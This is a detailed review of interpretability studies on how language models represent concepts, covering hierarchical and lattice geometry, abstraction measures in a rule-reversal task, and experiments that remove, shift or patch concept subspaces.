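Consider a tree with seven words. "Organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Swapping the plant and animal branches leaves all the distances in the tree unchanged. Because of this symmetry, each component can either treat the two branches alike or give them opposite signs. The same applies to bird and fish, and to flower and tree. With the fitted formula for association, the four strongest components are:

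| Component | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: all seven words have the same sign | 3.47 |
| 2 | The plant branch from the animal branch | 2.71 |
| 3 and 4 | Flower from tree, and bird from fish | 1.80 each |

Nava and Wyart prove that this coarse-to-fine order holds for symmetric binary trees of any depth if association is positive and decreases with distance. The split between larger branches has a larger eigenvalue because related words on each side reinforce one another. The distinctions are ordered by how much variance they account for, and by the rule of Saxe and colleagues, those that account for more should also be learned earlier.

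To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart sampled 15-word binary trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 starting words. They compared the leading components predicted by the theory with those of vectors built from the Wikipedia counts, and with those of Gemma 2B's token vectors. Both matched the theory better than shuffled vectors did. They also matched it better than a stricter control, which kept the same 15 vectors and shuffled only their positions in the tree. With seven-word trees, Nava and Wyart could use 144 starting words, and for most of these the match was better than in the stricter control.

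Centred but unwhitened Gemma vectors gave similar results, so this finding does not depend on whitening, unlike Park and colleagues' right angles. The match was much weaker, though still stronger than in the controls, for activations from the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model. The theory also leaves out ambiguous words, whose meaning a language model has to infer from context.

Nava and Wyart then applied Park and colleagues' main test to artificial vectors built from the fitted association formula. The cosines between parents and refinements again clustered near 0, though with more scatter than in Gemma. With random parents, they were again far from 0. The angles were not exactly 90 degrees even without noise. Nava and Wyart conclude that the pattern in Gemma need not reflect any mechanism specific to hierarchy, because word statistics can produce it.

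This is a persuasive alternative, but Nava and Wyart built the artificial vectors from distances in WordNet rather than raw word counts, so the vectors contained the hierarchy from the start and lacked the irregularities of real text. The Wikipedia vectors had those irregularities and matched the predicted components, but that was a different test. Running Park and colleagues' test on the Wikipedia vectors would make the comparison more direct.

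### Concepts as combinations of attributes

Categories need not form a tree. A dog is both a mammal and a pet, and neither category contains the other. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) uses a lattice, a more flexible structure in which any two concepts have a most specific concept that covers both (their join) and a most general concept that falls under both (their meet).

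Xiong defines a concept by its attributes, such as "can fly" or "lays eggs". Each attribute has a direction in activation space and a threshold, and the points beyond the threshold form a half-space. The concept is the region where the half-spaces of its attributes overlap. Adding "can hunt" to the attributes of a bird leaves a smaller region for birds of prey. Narrower concepts therefore lie inside broader ones, and refinements don't have to be perpendicular.

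Xiong proves that directions and thresholds of this kind always yield a lattice, which follows from a standard theorem that applies to any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes. Random directions would also yield a lattice, so finding one is no more evidence of learning than finding a simplex is. The evidence comes from how well the lattice matches human categories.

For that comparison, Xiong took animals, plants, foods, events and cognitive concepts from WordNet and had GPT-4o label their attributes. In three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, linear directions recovered the labels with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 78% to 83% for the physical domains and 70% to 75% for the abstract ones. Random directions scored 45% to 50%, and a simpler method based on category averages scored 50% to 68%.

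Xiong also used the attributes to infer which concepts fall under which others. The best F1 score was 77%, for animals in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The attribute method scored higher than the category averages in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was plants in Mistral-7B, where it scored 57% against 61%. Among LLaMA-3 models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones did only modestly better on physical concepts but much better on abstract ones.

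The examples of meets and joins are less convincing. For sparrow and robin, the top result for the join is "avian", which fits. For horse and zebra, the top results for the meet include "pony", "stallion" and "mare", none of which is a zebra. The meet operation seems to find words similar to one or both inputs, rather than things that belong to both categories. Xiong's baselines also do not show how much of the performance could be achieved with word statistics alone. Animals that fly often appear near words such as "wing" and "nest", so vectors built from word counts might recover many of the same attributes.

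### What the hierarchy shows beyond word statistics

The geometry of the readout is good evidence that a model's token vectors encode which words belong to related categories, because untrained and shuffled vectors do not reproduce the similarities between siblings or the coarse-to-fine components. But vectors built from word counts also have those components, even though word2vec has no layers and gives a word the same vector in every context. So finding these components in Gemma doesn't show that it can do more with categories than word2vec can.

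Nava and Wyart go further and write that the organization "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their results support the first half of this claim better than the second. A language model learns to predict words, so it could acquire a hierarchy from word statistics because the hierarchy improves its predictions. Evidence that the hierarchy comes from word statistics does not establish whether the model uses it.

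Testing whether a model uses a hierarchy of concepts requires looking beyond the readout. Suppose a model reads that an invented animal is a mammal and must then infer that it feeds its young on milk. If changing the mammal component of the activation changed that inference but not unrelated answers, this would be evidence that the model uses the hierarchy. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) takes a step toward such a test by fitting linear maps from a narrow concept's activation in one layer to a broader concept's activation in a later one. Unlike Park and colleagues' method, this method can handle names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player". The paper also distinguishes recovering or steering a parent concept from the stronger causal test of whether an edit is consistent with the rest of the hierarchy.

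Harmfulness is even harder to study in the readout, because it is a property of a whole request, not a category of next words. Golechha and colleagues raise the same difficulty for truthfulness and sycophancy. A shortcut would also be hard to detect in the readout, because weapon names could form the same hierarchy of guns, knives and bombs whether the model refused requests for being harmful or for mentioning a weapon.

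## Neuroscience measures applied to language models in a rule-reversal task

Zeng and Wang studied how language models represent which of two hidden sets of rules currently applies, a concept that has no word of its own in the text. They wrote a text version of the task that Courellis and colleagues gave to epilepsy patients, and calculated cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) and the parallelism score (PS) from the models' activations. Unlike the neuroscientists, they could also retrain the models and check whether geometry and behaviour changed together.

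### Four nonsense words and two hidden contexts

Each session uses four made-up words, such as "baf", "teq", "zir" and "dru". On each trial the model reads one word and has to answer "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5, and a wrong one earns nothing. The correct answers depend on which of two contexts applies, and switching contexts reverses the correct answer for every word. The context switches without warning after a block of 15 to 32 trials, and a session has 10 to 16 blocks.

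Suppose that "baf" and "teq" require "left" and the other two words require "right". After a switch, the model answers "left" to "baf" and is wrong. If it has learned four separate associations, it will correct its answer to "baf" but get each of the other words wrong the next time it appears. If it infers that all the rules have reversed, it will answer "right" the first time it sees "teq" after the switch. The words change from session to session, so the model can't rely on their meanings.

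Zeng and Wang classify a session as showing inference if, across all switches, the model's accuracy on the first new word after the initial error is significantly above 50%. With 12 switches, this requires at least ten correct answers. They discard sessions in which the model was not reliably correct just before the switches, because a model that never learned the old rules cannot reverse them.

A model could pass this test without any reusable representation of context. By the tenth block, several earlier blocks have used the same rules. The model could find an earlier line that matches the latest one, such as "baf right $5", and copy the answer given for "teq" nearby. This resembles the look-up table that Bernardi and colleagues could not rule out in monkeys. Copying would fail at the first switch, when the second context is still new, but the classification pools all the switches.

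### How often models and people inferred the switch

The researchers ran 30 sessions with each of 11 open models. These were Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Inference appeared in about 53 of the 328 sessions that passed the screening (16.2%). It was more common in larger models, and its frequency had a correlation of 0.83 with the logarithm of model size. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, generally did better than the open ones, but they contributed only 27 usable sessions, and their activations are not public.

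In sessions with inference, accuracy fell to nearly 0% on the first trial after a switch, then rose on the second to over 90% for people and about 80% for models. Zeng and Wang interpret the similar curves as evidence of a shared mechanism. But the classification selects these sessions for high accuracy on the second trial, so a sharp recovery is largely guaranteed. Across all sessions with the open models, accuracy on the second trial averaged 45%. Relearning each word separately would give an accuracy near zero on that trial, so many sessions in the "no inference" group probably contain partial success or guessing.

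People showed inference more often than models did, but the selection of participants favoured this result. The researchers recruited 58 people online and excluded the 17 whose overall accuracy was below 80%, but applied no such threshold to the models. Someone who relearned each word separately, and made no other mistakes, would make four errors in an average block of 23 or 24 trials. Their accuracy would be about 83%, so a few more errors would exclude them.

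People and models also received different feedback. People saw the result of their own choice. According to the paper's methods, the models' prompt listed the correct response and its reward for every completed trial, whatever the model had predicted. The prompt therefore never showed the model's mistakes, and a reversal appeared only as a new line that contradicted the old rules. Because there were only two possible answers, that line gave the same information as a $0 reward, but the difference could still affect behaviour. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a simpler reversal task for Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. When Centaur had to continue from its own choices, it responded only weakly to the reversal, and in some runs kept choosing the option that was no longer rewarded.

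### Conditions and controls

Four words in two contexts make eight conditions, which Zeng and Wang label by context, correct response and reward. The conditions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and four of these splits have an obvious meaning: context, response, reward, and which pair of words the current word belongs to. The researchers recorded activations just before each word and just after it, when the model was about to answer. For the main analysis, they joined the activations from all the intermediate layers into one vector. They used only trials that the model answered correctly, sampling 15 per condition.

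To build the null control for decoding accuracy, the researchers shuffled the labels. For CCGP and PS, they instead shuffled the order of the activation's dimensions, separately for each condition. This keeps the individual values but destroys any direction that the conditions share. They called a difference significant only if sessions with inference scored higher than those without and higher than 95% of the control scores. The difference also had to pass a permutation test that randomly reassigned the labels "inference" and "no inference", with a correction for the 35 splits.

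These controls do not include an untrained copy of each model, which would show how much of the geometry comes from the text itself. They also do not account for position in the text. Each context lasts for a block of consecutive trials, so if activations drift gradually over a long text, a probe could recover the context partly from position, and it would also succeed on held-out words from the same blocks. A better control would keep the blocks intact and assign contexts to them at random.

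### Two ways of computing CCGP for context

The paper reports two versions of CCGP for context, which give very different numbers. The first follows Bernardi and colleagues and holds out one condition from each context. The second trains the classifier to tell the contexts apart using one pair of words and tests it on a different pair. PS also has two versions. One keeps the best matching between conditions, as in the monkey study, and the other always matches each word with itself in the other context.

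| Measure for context | Time | No inference | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCGP, one condition per context held out | Before the word | 0.884 | 0.911 |
| CCGP, one condition per context held out | After the word | 0.576 | 0.666 |
| CCGP, pair of words held out | Before the word | 0.762 | 0.818 |
| CCGP, pair of words held out | After the word | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| PS, best matching | Before the word | 0.598 | 0.702 |
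| PS, best matching | After the word | 0.468 | 0.549 |
| PS, same word matched | Before the word | 0.367 | 0.446 |
| PS, same word matched | After the word | 0.407 | 0.495 |

The first version of CCGP is low after the word appears, probably because the word misleads the classifier. In 12 of the 16 possible splits, the held-out conditions involve different words, such as "baf" in context 1 and "teq" in context 2. The training data then includes "baf" only in context 2 and "teq" only in context 1, so a classifier that uses the word to predict the context will get both held-out conditions wrong. A classifier that relied entirely on the word would score 0% on these 12 splits and 50% on the other four, for an average of 12.5%. In the lowest third of layers, where activations encode the word almost perfectly, CCGP for context in the original models is about 29%, well below 50%.

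In the second version, every training word appears in both contexts, so the word is not a false clue to the context. The scores of 0.754 and 0.850 are therefore better evidence of how well the representation of context carries over from one word to another. The score in the first version can rise merely because the word's identity has become weaker relative to the context. This explanation fits one of the paper's control analyses, in which removing the directions for word, response and reward partly restored context CCGP and PS after the word appeared, while removing the same number of random directions did not.

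### A high score without inference

In sessions without inference, CCGP by the first version is already 0.884 before the word appears. Ordinary decoding accuracy is 0.895, nearly the same, because the conditions within a context differ at this point only in which word comes next, and the model cannot predict that word. A held-out condition is therefore not really new to the classifier, and a high CCGP shows little more than that the context is decodable.

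PS before the word needs similar caution. If the conditions within a context do not differ systematically, the four context directions differ mainly because each comes from averages of only 15 noisy trials. The rise in PS from 0.598 to 0.702 may then reflect a stronger context signal rather than a change in how parallel the underlying directions are.

The score of 0.884 shows that a model can have a clear, transferable representation of context and still fail to apply the new rules to an unseen word. High CCGP is therefore not evidence that the model uses the concept. However, the failure is less surprising given which trials the score covers. Inference matters in the few trials after a switch, but the score averages over all correct trials, most of which come later in the block, after the model has read many examples of the current rules. The activations could represent context clearly by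 then and poorly on the trials that test inference. Computing CCGP separately for the first few trials after each switch would show whether the model represented the new context when it gave the wrong answer.

### How sessions with inference differed

After the word appeared, context CCGP across pairs of words was 0.850 in sessions with inference and 0.754 in those without. PS was 0.495 with inference and 0.407 without. The scores were highest in the top third of layers, where CCGP was 0.916 with inference and 0.814 without. Under the first version of CCGP, the difference between sessions with and without inference was also concentrated in those layers, at 0.155, and was weaker or inconsistent in the lower and middle layers.

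Other variables did not become more abstract when context did. The response was easier to decode in sessions with inference, but its directions were less parallel. For reward, both CCGP and PS fell. Word identity had a CCGP of 0.99 and a PS above 0.95 in both kinds of session. The word is printed in the prompt, so its parallel geometry may come almost directly from the input, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' theory.

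The change in PS is modest. A cosine of 0.407 corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees between the context directions for two words, and a cosine of 0.495 to about 60 degrees. Even in successful sessions, much of the shift between contexts is specific to the word, far from the single shared context axis in the paper's diagrams.

Model size could explain part of the difference. Larger models showed inference more often, and their activations also encoded context more clearly. Zeng and Wang pooled sessions from models of all sizes, and the permutation test shuffled labels across models, so it cannot distinguish a difference between sessions of the same model from a difference between large and small models. Comparing sessions within each model would distinguish them, although the smallest models may have too few successful sessions.

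In the one within-session comparison, models that generally showed inference had weaker context geometry when they made errors, especially as measured by PS. Model size cannot explain this difference. But many errors fall on the first trial after a switch, when the model has had no chance to learn that the context has changed. If its activations still represent the old context, labeling them with the new one would make the geometry look weaker.

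### Training on the task

To test the link more directly, Zeng and Wang trained the open models in two ways. Both used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The first was ordinary next-token prediction on complete sessions of the task, with different nonsense words from those in the final test. The loss covered only the responses and rewards, and it skipped the trial just after each switch, where the correct answer is unpredictable.

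The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, and accuracy on the first new word after the error rose from 45% to 77%. Context PS rose from 0.481 to 0.638, and context CCGP (first version) rose from 0.591 to 0.666. Most of the change was in the middle and higher layers.

Sessions with inference already had higher scores before training, so having more of them after training would raise the averages even if the geometry within each kind of session stayed the same. Weighting the original models' scores by the new proportions of sessions gives a CCGP of 0.644, which accounts for about 70% of the increase. The same calculation gives a PS of only 0.530. Training therefore made the context directions more parallel than they had been even in the original models' successful sessions.

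This experiment shows that a model can develop more parallel context directions just by learning to predict the task. The change in geometry may not have caused the better answers, though, because training could have improved inference in some other way and changed the geometry as a side effect.

### Training on the geometry alone

The second kind of training reversed the procedure, leaving out next-token prediction and using only a geometric loss called GeoStruct. For the context variable, the loss takes the average activations for the eight conditions and forms four difference vectors between context 1 and context 2, one for each combination of response and reward. It penalizes any angle between these four vectors. The loss does the same for the response and reward variables, and adds the three penalties.

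Inference then appeared in 43.2% of sessions, up from 16.2%. Accuracy on the first new word rose from 45% to 63%. The effect depended on which layers the loss acted on:

| Layers in the geometric loss | Gain in accuracy on the first new word |
|---|---|
| Lowest third | 5 points (not significant) |
| Middle third | 17 points |
| Highest third | 21 points |
| All | 18 points |

The gains in geometry result partly from the loss itself, which rewards the model for making the difference vectors parallel. PS measures how parallel those vectors are, so a higher PS mainly confirms that the training worked. Training at the highest third of layers raised PS there to about 0.87.

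The gain in CCGP is also less independent of the loss than it looks. The loss compares contexts while holding the response fixed. Because a word's correct response changes with the context, each difference vector compares two different words. Differences in word identity make these vectors point in different directions, so the model can reduce the loss by making identity weaker relative to context, which also raises the first version of CCGP.

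The improvement in behaviour is more informative, because the loss did not depend on the model's answers. It is the paper's best evidence that changing activations in this way can cause more inference, and it makes the geometry harder to dismiss as a by-product of practice at predicting answers.

However, the training did more than straighten existing directions. The researchers sorted activations by the true context and the correct response, so the loss contained information about both. Producing parallel context vectors in new sessions also requires inferring the context from the preceding text. The model's inference may have improved because it tracked the context more accurately, whether or not the directions were parallel. Repeating the training with shuffled context labels would help separate these explanations, as would training the model to make context easier to decode without making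 its directions more parallel.

The comparison between layers is a partial control, since the same loss on the same text had little effect when applied to the lowest layers. But a loss on higher layers can adjust more weights, including those of every layer below, so the comparison does not isolate the role of the higher layers' geometry.

Parallelism also does not determine how much inference a model shows. Training on the highest layers produced a PS of about 0.87 in those layers and raised accuracy by 21 points, while next-token training produced a PS of 0.638 over all layers and raised accuracy by 32 points. The two PS values aren't strictly comparable because they come from different sets of layers, but there is no sign of a fixed PS at which inference appears.

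### The comparison with the hippocampus

Zeng and Wang call the models' higher layers a "hippocampal-like functional band" because, in both people and models, context has a more abstract geometry when inference succeeds. People and models differ more before the stimulus, when abstract context geometry accompanied successful inference in the patients, but context was highly decodable in the models whether or not inference succeeded. Zeng and Wang suggest that the model still has the evidence about context in the preceding text, while a person has to remember it.

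The name also suggests a closer anatomical likeness than the data support. The hippocampus stood out among six recorded brain areas, whereas the "band" is the upper third of the model's layers, each of which receives the output of the one below. Scores could be higher there simply because more layers have combined the current word with the earlier trials. The online participants provided no brain data, so the comparison relies on recordings from different people doing a version of the task with images.

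### Related evidence and newer models

No replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest independent study is *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026). They gave eight open models a series of sentences, each with one of two labels, and asked for the label of the next sentence. They assigned each label by which side of a chosen principal component of the activations the sentence fell on. Models learned the labels well when the component accounted for much of the variance, and poorly when it accounted for little.

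As the models became more accurate, the two groups of sentences became easier to separate in the last layer. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with manifold capacity, a measure of how easily a flat boundary can separate two groups. This supports a general link between geometry and learning from a prompt, but Xiong and colleagues did not measure CCGP or PS, and they did not intervene on the geometry. Their correlation also combines easy tasks with hard ones and short prompts with long ones, so many other measures would correlate strongly with accuracy. They found that some simple linear learning rules, applied to the same activations, were more accurate than the models. The activations therefore contained information that the models did not fully use, as with the context signal in the reversal task.

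Zeng and Wang measured the internals of models from 2024, and nobody has published the same measurements for current ones. Behaviour in newer models suggests that reversals were still difficult at the end of 2025. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three models choose repeatedly between two options whose chances of paying off changed without warning. People switched after about half of their losses. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash switched after 21% to 24% of theirs, and DeepSeek-V3.2 after only 4%. The better option usually failed 20% of the time, so staying after a single loss was often sensible. The task also had no unseen words, so it tested how quickly models adapt but not whether they transfer a reversal from one item to another.

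The rule-reversal task is simple. Its two contexts are exact opposites, and the prompt gives the correct answer after every trial. A concept such as harmfulness has no clean reversal, and eight conditions cannot cover all its combinations with other variables. The geometric loss also needs the concept's true value for every training example, which is easy to supply for an artificial context but much harder for a contested property of real requests.

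A more specific causal test would change only the context component of an activation while the model is running, without changing the weights. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, did this for a different task, in which models saw some examples and then had to name an object from a description. They corrupted the examples in the prompt, then restored only the part of the activation in a subspace for object concepts. In Llama 3.1 70B, this recovered up to about 90% of the lost log-probability of the correct word, far more than restoring a random subspace of the same size. In the reversal task, researchers could use the same method to replace the old context component with the new one just before an unseen word and check whether the answer flips.

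## Removing and replacing concept subspaces in pretrained models

Zeng and Wang retrained their models, but researchers can also edit the activations of a model that is already trained. They usually edit only the part that lies in one subspace, by removing it, shifting it, or replacing it with the corresponding part from another run.

### What each edit can show

If h is an activation and Ph is the part of it inside the concept subspace, removal leaves h − Ph. The researcher then trains a new probe on what remains, because the old one relies on the removed directions and would fail even if the activation also encoded the concept elsewhere. If the new probe fails too, the subspace held nearly all the information about the concept that a linear probe could read.

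That result concerns where the information is and doesn't involve the model's output. To learn whether the model uses the information, the researcher has to let the model continue from h − Ph and see whether its answers change. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) traces this test to the amnesic probing of Elazar and colleagues (2021), who found that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much a task depends on the information.

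Displacement moves the activation within the subspace, for example from the average for one value of a concept to the average for another. If the probe's prediction then changes to the new value, the probe uses that direction. If the model's output changes as expected, later layers probably use it too.

Patching takes two runs of the model, A and B, and copies the subspace part of one into the other:

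h_B + P(h_A − h_B).

Patching copies in values that the model produced on another input, while a displacement built from averages may not match anything the model produces. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to store a hunting rifle. An auditor could replace the weapon-word part of the model's activation with the same part from a question about storing a bicycle. If the model then answered, the refusal would have depended on the weapon words. Patching also needs comparisons, such as patching a random subspace of the same size and patching the complement (everything outside the subspace).

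### Two timers in ten models

Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, applied removal and displacement to two variables that change independently over a text. Each document has 48 short sentences, such as "The lamp is bright" and "Der Fluss ist breit" ("The river is wide"). The language alternates between English and German every three sentences, and the topic alternates between house and field every four. Nothing else marks the changes. The two variables are timers, one counting the sentences since the last change of language and the other counting those since the last change of topic. The analysis uses the values 0, 1 and 2 for each timer, and all nine combinations are about equally common.

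The researchers recorded the middle-layer activation at the end of each sentence in ten open models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each timer, the average activations for the three values define a plane. They used separate sets of documents to fit the planes, train the probes and test the probes. Chance accuracy is 33.3%.

| Probe | Nothing removed | Its own plane removed | The other timer's plane removed |
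|---|---|---|---|
| Language timer | 89.7% | 42.6% | 88.8% |
| Topic timer | 48.6% | 39.9% | 48.1% |

Removing the language timer's own plane cut its signal above chance by 84%, while removing the topic timer's plane cut it by 1.6%. For the topic timer, removing its own plane cut the signal above chance by 57%, and removing the language timer's plane cut it by 2.8%. The topic result is weaker evidence because the probe started only 15 points above chance.

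The pattern held when Zhang and Marin-Llobet left out sentences in which a change had just occurred, so the probes were detecting more than the change. It also appeared in dialogues written by people, where one timer counted utterances since a common type of dialogue act and the other counted utterances since an expression of emotion. In these dialogues, removing the other timer's plane did about 13% as much damage to a timer as removing its own.

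### Factoring without right angles

The angle between the closest directions in the two planes averages 53.9 degrees, compared with about 80 degrees expected for unrelated planes in the same space. The planes are therefore not perpendicular, even though the removal is this selective.

A simple example shows how both findings can hold. If the direction for shape is (1, 0) and the direction for colour is (0.6, 0.8), the two meet at 53 degrees. Removing the shape axis removes the 0.6 component of colour but leaves the 0.8 component, so a new probe can still detect colour unless the data are very noisy. A probe restricted to the shape axis can also recover some information about colour, because the 0.6 component lies along that axis.

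The timer planes overlap in this second sense too. A probe restricted to the language timer's plane read the language timer with an accuracy 44 points above chance, and a probe restricted to the topic timer's plane read it with an accuracy 17 points above chance. But planes fitted to shuffled labels gave about 11 points, so most of the 17 is not specific to the topic timer. In one of the ten models, SmolLM2, the shuffled plane gave higher accuracy than the topic timer's plane.

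Much of the overlap comes from a single shared direction, which carries almost half of the language plane's signal. Without it, the remaining directions meet at 78 degrees. In a related test, a single plane fitted to six kinds of change at once, including changes of speaker tag and punctuation, recovered 78.5% of the signal in planes fitted to each kind separately. The models therefore seem to have a general code for how recently something changed, plus a part specific to each kind of change. The angle also depends on the method of measurement, as it did for Park and colleagues' token vectors. When the researchers first whitened the variation within each timer value, the planes were about as far apart as unrelated ones.

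A more direct test of factoring is whether the timers' contributions add. Zhang and Marin-Llobet wrote the average activation for language value a and topic value b as

μ(a, b) = m + u_a + v_b + ε_ab,

where m is the overall mean, u_a and v_b are the separate contributions, and ε_ab is the interaction component. The interaction made up 10.1% of the variance among the nine averages. In artificial data whose true averages were exactly additive, sampling error alone produced 5.2%, so about half of the measured interaction would appear by chance. Shuffled labels gave about 50%. Pure noise should give that figure, because four of the eight independent differences among nine averages belong to the interaction. On new documents, the additive formula explained 81.0% of the variance, slightly more than the 78.2% explained by nine separately estimated averages.

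Shai and colleagues found nearly orthogonal subspaces for factors in synthetic data, but the timers show that contributions can add without being orthogonal. An auditor who required orthogonality would wrongly conclude that these models had failed to separate the two variables.

The factoring is much cleaner for the language timer than for the topic timer. The researchers compared each timer's directions across the values of the other timer, which amounts to a parallelism score (PS). For the language timer, the average cosine was 0.855. The cosine between two halves of the documents, with the other timer held fixed, was 0.889, which is about the highest value noise allows. For the topic timer, the corresponding values were 0.331 and 0.587, so its direction changes considerably with the language timer. The overall interaction is low despite this, probably because the language timer contributes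 more of the variance.

Factoring did not improve with scale. In Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the interaction stayed between 12% and 16%, with no trend. With longer timers, up to 51 values, removing the other timer's plane did gradually more damage, but still only about 6% as much as removing the timer's own plane.

### A readable timer that did not drive the output

Zhang and Marin-Llobet also moved activations from the average for one timer value to the average for another. The probe's output then matched the new value in 94.2% of cases, compared with 6.6% after a random move of the same length. When they moved activations only halfway, the probe's output for the intended timer changed in 47.6% of cases, and its output for the other timer stayed the same in 93.2%. The high success rate is unsurprising because the probe had been trained to separate the groups whose averages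 define the move.

To test the output on a behaviour that depends on timing, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to English and German versions of the same next sentence. After three sentences in one language, a switch is due if the language has been alternating every three sentences, but not if it has been alternating every four. All ten models favoured a switch more strongly in the first case, by 1.8 to 4.1 in log odds, after the researchers subtracted the same comparison made one sentence earlier. But an untrained copy of one model scored −3.8, so something in the texts other than learned timing can also shift this score a lot.

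They then moved the language timer from 1 to 2, which should raise the odds of a language change if the model uses that plane to predict when one is due. The average effect was 0.005 in log odds, and the largest in any model was 0.025. Moving the topic timer by the same distance had an average effect of 0.009. The language move had the larger effect in five of the ten models, the number expected by chance.

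The timer was readable and the output depended on the schedule, but this edit did not show a link between them. The result covers only one move, at one token in one layer. Later layers could have recovered the true timer from the earlier sentences, which the edit left untouched. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning, lists other reasons why moving an activation along a probe's direction might fail. The model's encoding may be distributed or nonlinear, the edit may push the activation outside its normal range, or the probe may miss part of the relevant subspace. The paper draws no conclusion in either direction from its own steering test, which failed a check on the method.

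Other studies have found clearer mismatches between what a probe can decode and what affects the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects in an image. In the final layer, a probe could decode the count from the objects' activations, but patching those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. A single probe can also combine information the model uses with information it doesn't. In Gemma-2-9B, Tiwari and colleagues flipped up to 27% of answers by removing features that affected both a truth probe and the model's output, but only 6% by removing features that affected just the probe.

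### Copying a task from one prompt to another

Patching has produced much larger effects on output, especially in studies of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a theory of linear regression. If a family of tasks varies in only a few dimensions, the main error in learning a new task depends on the number of those dimensions, not on the size of the whole space. The theory does not prove anything about transformers, but it suggests that they might represent the task in a small subspace.

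To check this, the researchers gave Llama-3-8B twelve examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new query. They also gave it a corrupted prompt that broke the relation, for example by shuffling the answers. At layer 30 of 32, they then copied parts of the final token's activation from the intact run into the corrupted one. To choose which subspace to copy, they found the directions in which activations varied together with the output vectors of the correct answers. Of the 4,096 dimensions, 73 accounted for 98% of this shared variation.

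They repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-7B and also on a task where the examples showed whether to translate English words into French or Spanish. The table gives the accuracy after each edit.

| What they copied | Llama-3-8B, factual relations | Qwen2.5-7B, factual relations | Llama-3-8B, choice of language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 32.5% | about 0% |
| Whole activation | 65.5% | 57.0% | 52.6% |
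| Subspace (73, 45 and 92 dimensions) | 60.5% | 53.0% | 29.6% |
| Complement | 40.0% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| Intact prompt, for comparison | 66.0% | 57.0% | 73.0% |

In the first column, the subspace recovered 20.5 of the 26 lost points, or 78.8%, and the other 4,023 dimensions recovered none. The subspace recovered 83.7% of the lost points in Qwen2.5-7B and 40.5% in the translation task. Tang and colleagues also copied the subspace from a run on a different relation, and Llama then gave that relation's answer 58.8% of the time. The rate was 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% with one fitted to an unrelated task.

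These results show that the subspace affects the answer, but not that it carries the relation. The researchers fitted it to the output vectors of correct answers, two layers before the end, and the intact and corrupted runs contained the same query. If the query is France, the patch might therefore carry "Paris" instead of "the capital of". The swaps between relations also kept the same subject, so they are ambiguous in the same way. Copying the subspace from a run on France into one on Japan would help separate the two explanations, since a patch that carried the relation would produce "Tokyo".

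The complement's 0% also understates how much the rest of the activation matters. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues took the change that the examples cause in an activation and added parts of it to a run without examples. When the change came from twelve examples, adding the part in the complement gave 58% accuracy, compared with about 66% for the part in the subspace and 75% for the normal model.

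Patching a subspace can also change the output even if the model does not normally use that subspace, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose the first axis of an activation varies with a concept but has no effect on later layers, while the second affects the output but never varies with the concept. The activation is (1, 0) in the intact run and (−1, 0) in the corrupted one. Patching along the diagonal between the axes adds (1, 1) to the corrupted activation and gives (0, 1). The second coordinate, which was 0 in both runs, is now 1 and changes the output. Copying the whole activation would have had no effect. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, patching the whole activation worked at least as well as patching the subspace, so this simple form of the problem is unlikely there.

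### A subspace shared across layers

The objection about answers applies less to the subspace that Xu and colleagues patched in Llama 3.1 70B, because they found it without using the answers. They looked for structure in the activations for different objects, in their task of naming objects from descriptions, that stayed the same from layer 38 to layer 79. They used a permutation test to set the size of the subspace at 1,180 of 8,192 dimensions.

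At the best layers, recovery was 90.9% when the researchers corrupted the descriptions in the examples, 87.8% when they corrupted the words paired with those descriptions, and 98.2% when they corrupted the description of the object to be named. These peaks came around layers 40 to 42, halfway through the model, so the patch probably did more than copy a finished output. In the last case, though, the patch had to carry the identity of the object, because the corrupted prompt described a different one.

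Xu and colleagues also let the model continue after removing the subspace. In the most sensitive layers, the log-probability of the correct word fell by more than 1, so its probability fell to less than about 37% of its former value, but performance did not collapse. When they kept only the subspace, the model performed almost normally, except in the final layers. The subspace therefore holds nearly enough information for the task, but the model seems to have other routes to the answer. Because another route could compensate, a small effect from removing a subspace would not show that the model ignores it.

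Their displacement test, unlike the one on timers, had a strong effect on output. They took the difference between two objects' activations under one set of examples, adapted it to another set, and added it to one object's activation. At the best layer, this shifted the log odds towards the other object's word by 17. Adapting the difference required a rotation learned from other objects. The relations between objects thus carried over from one set of examples to another, but the individual directions did not have to stay parallel. PS could therefore miss this kind of structure.

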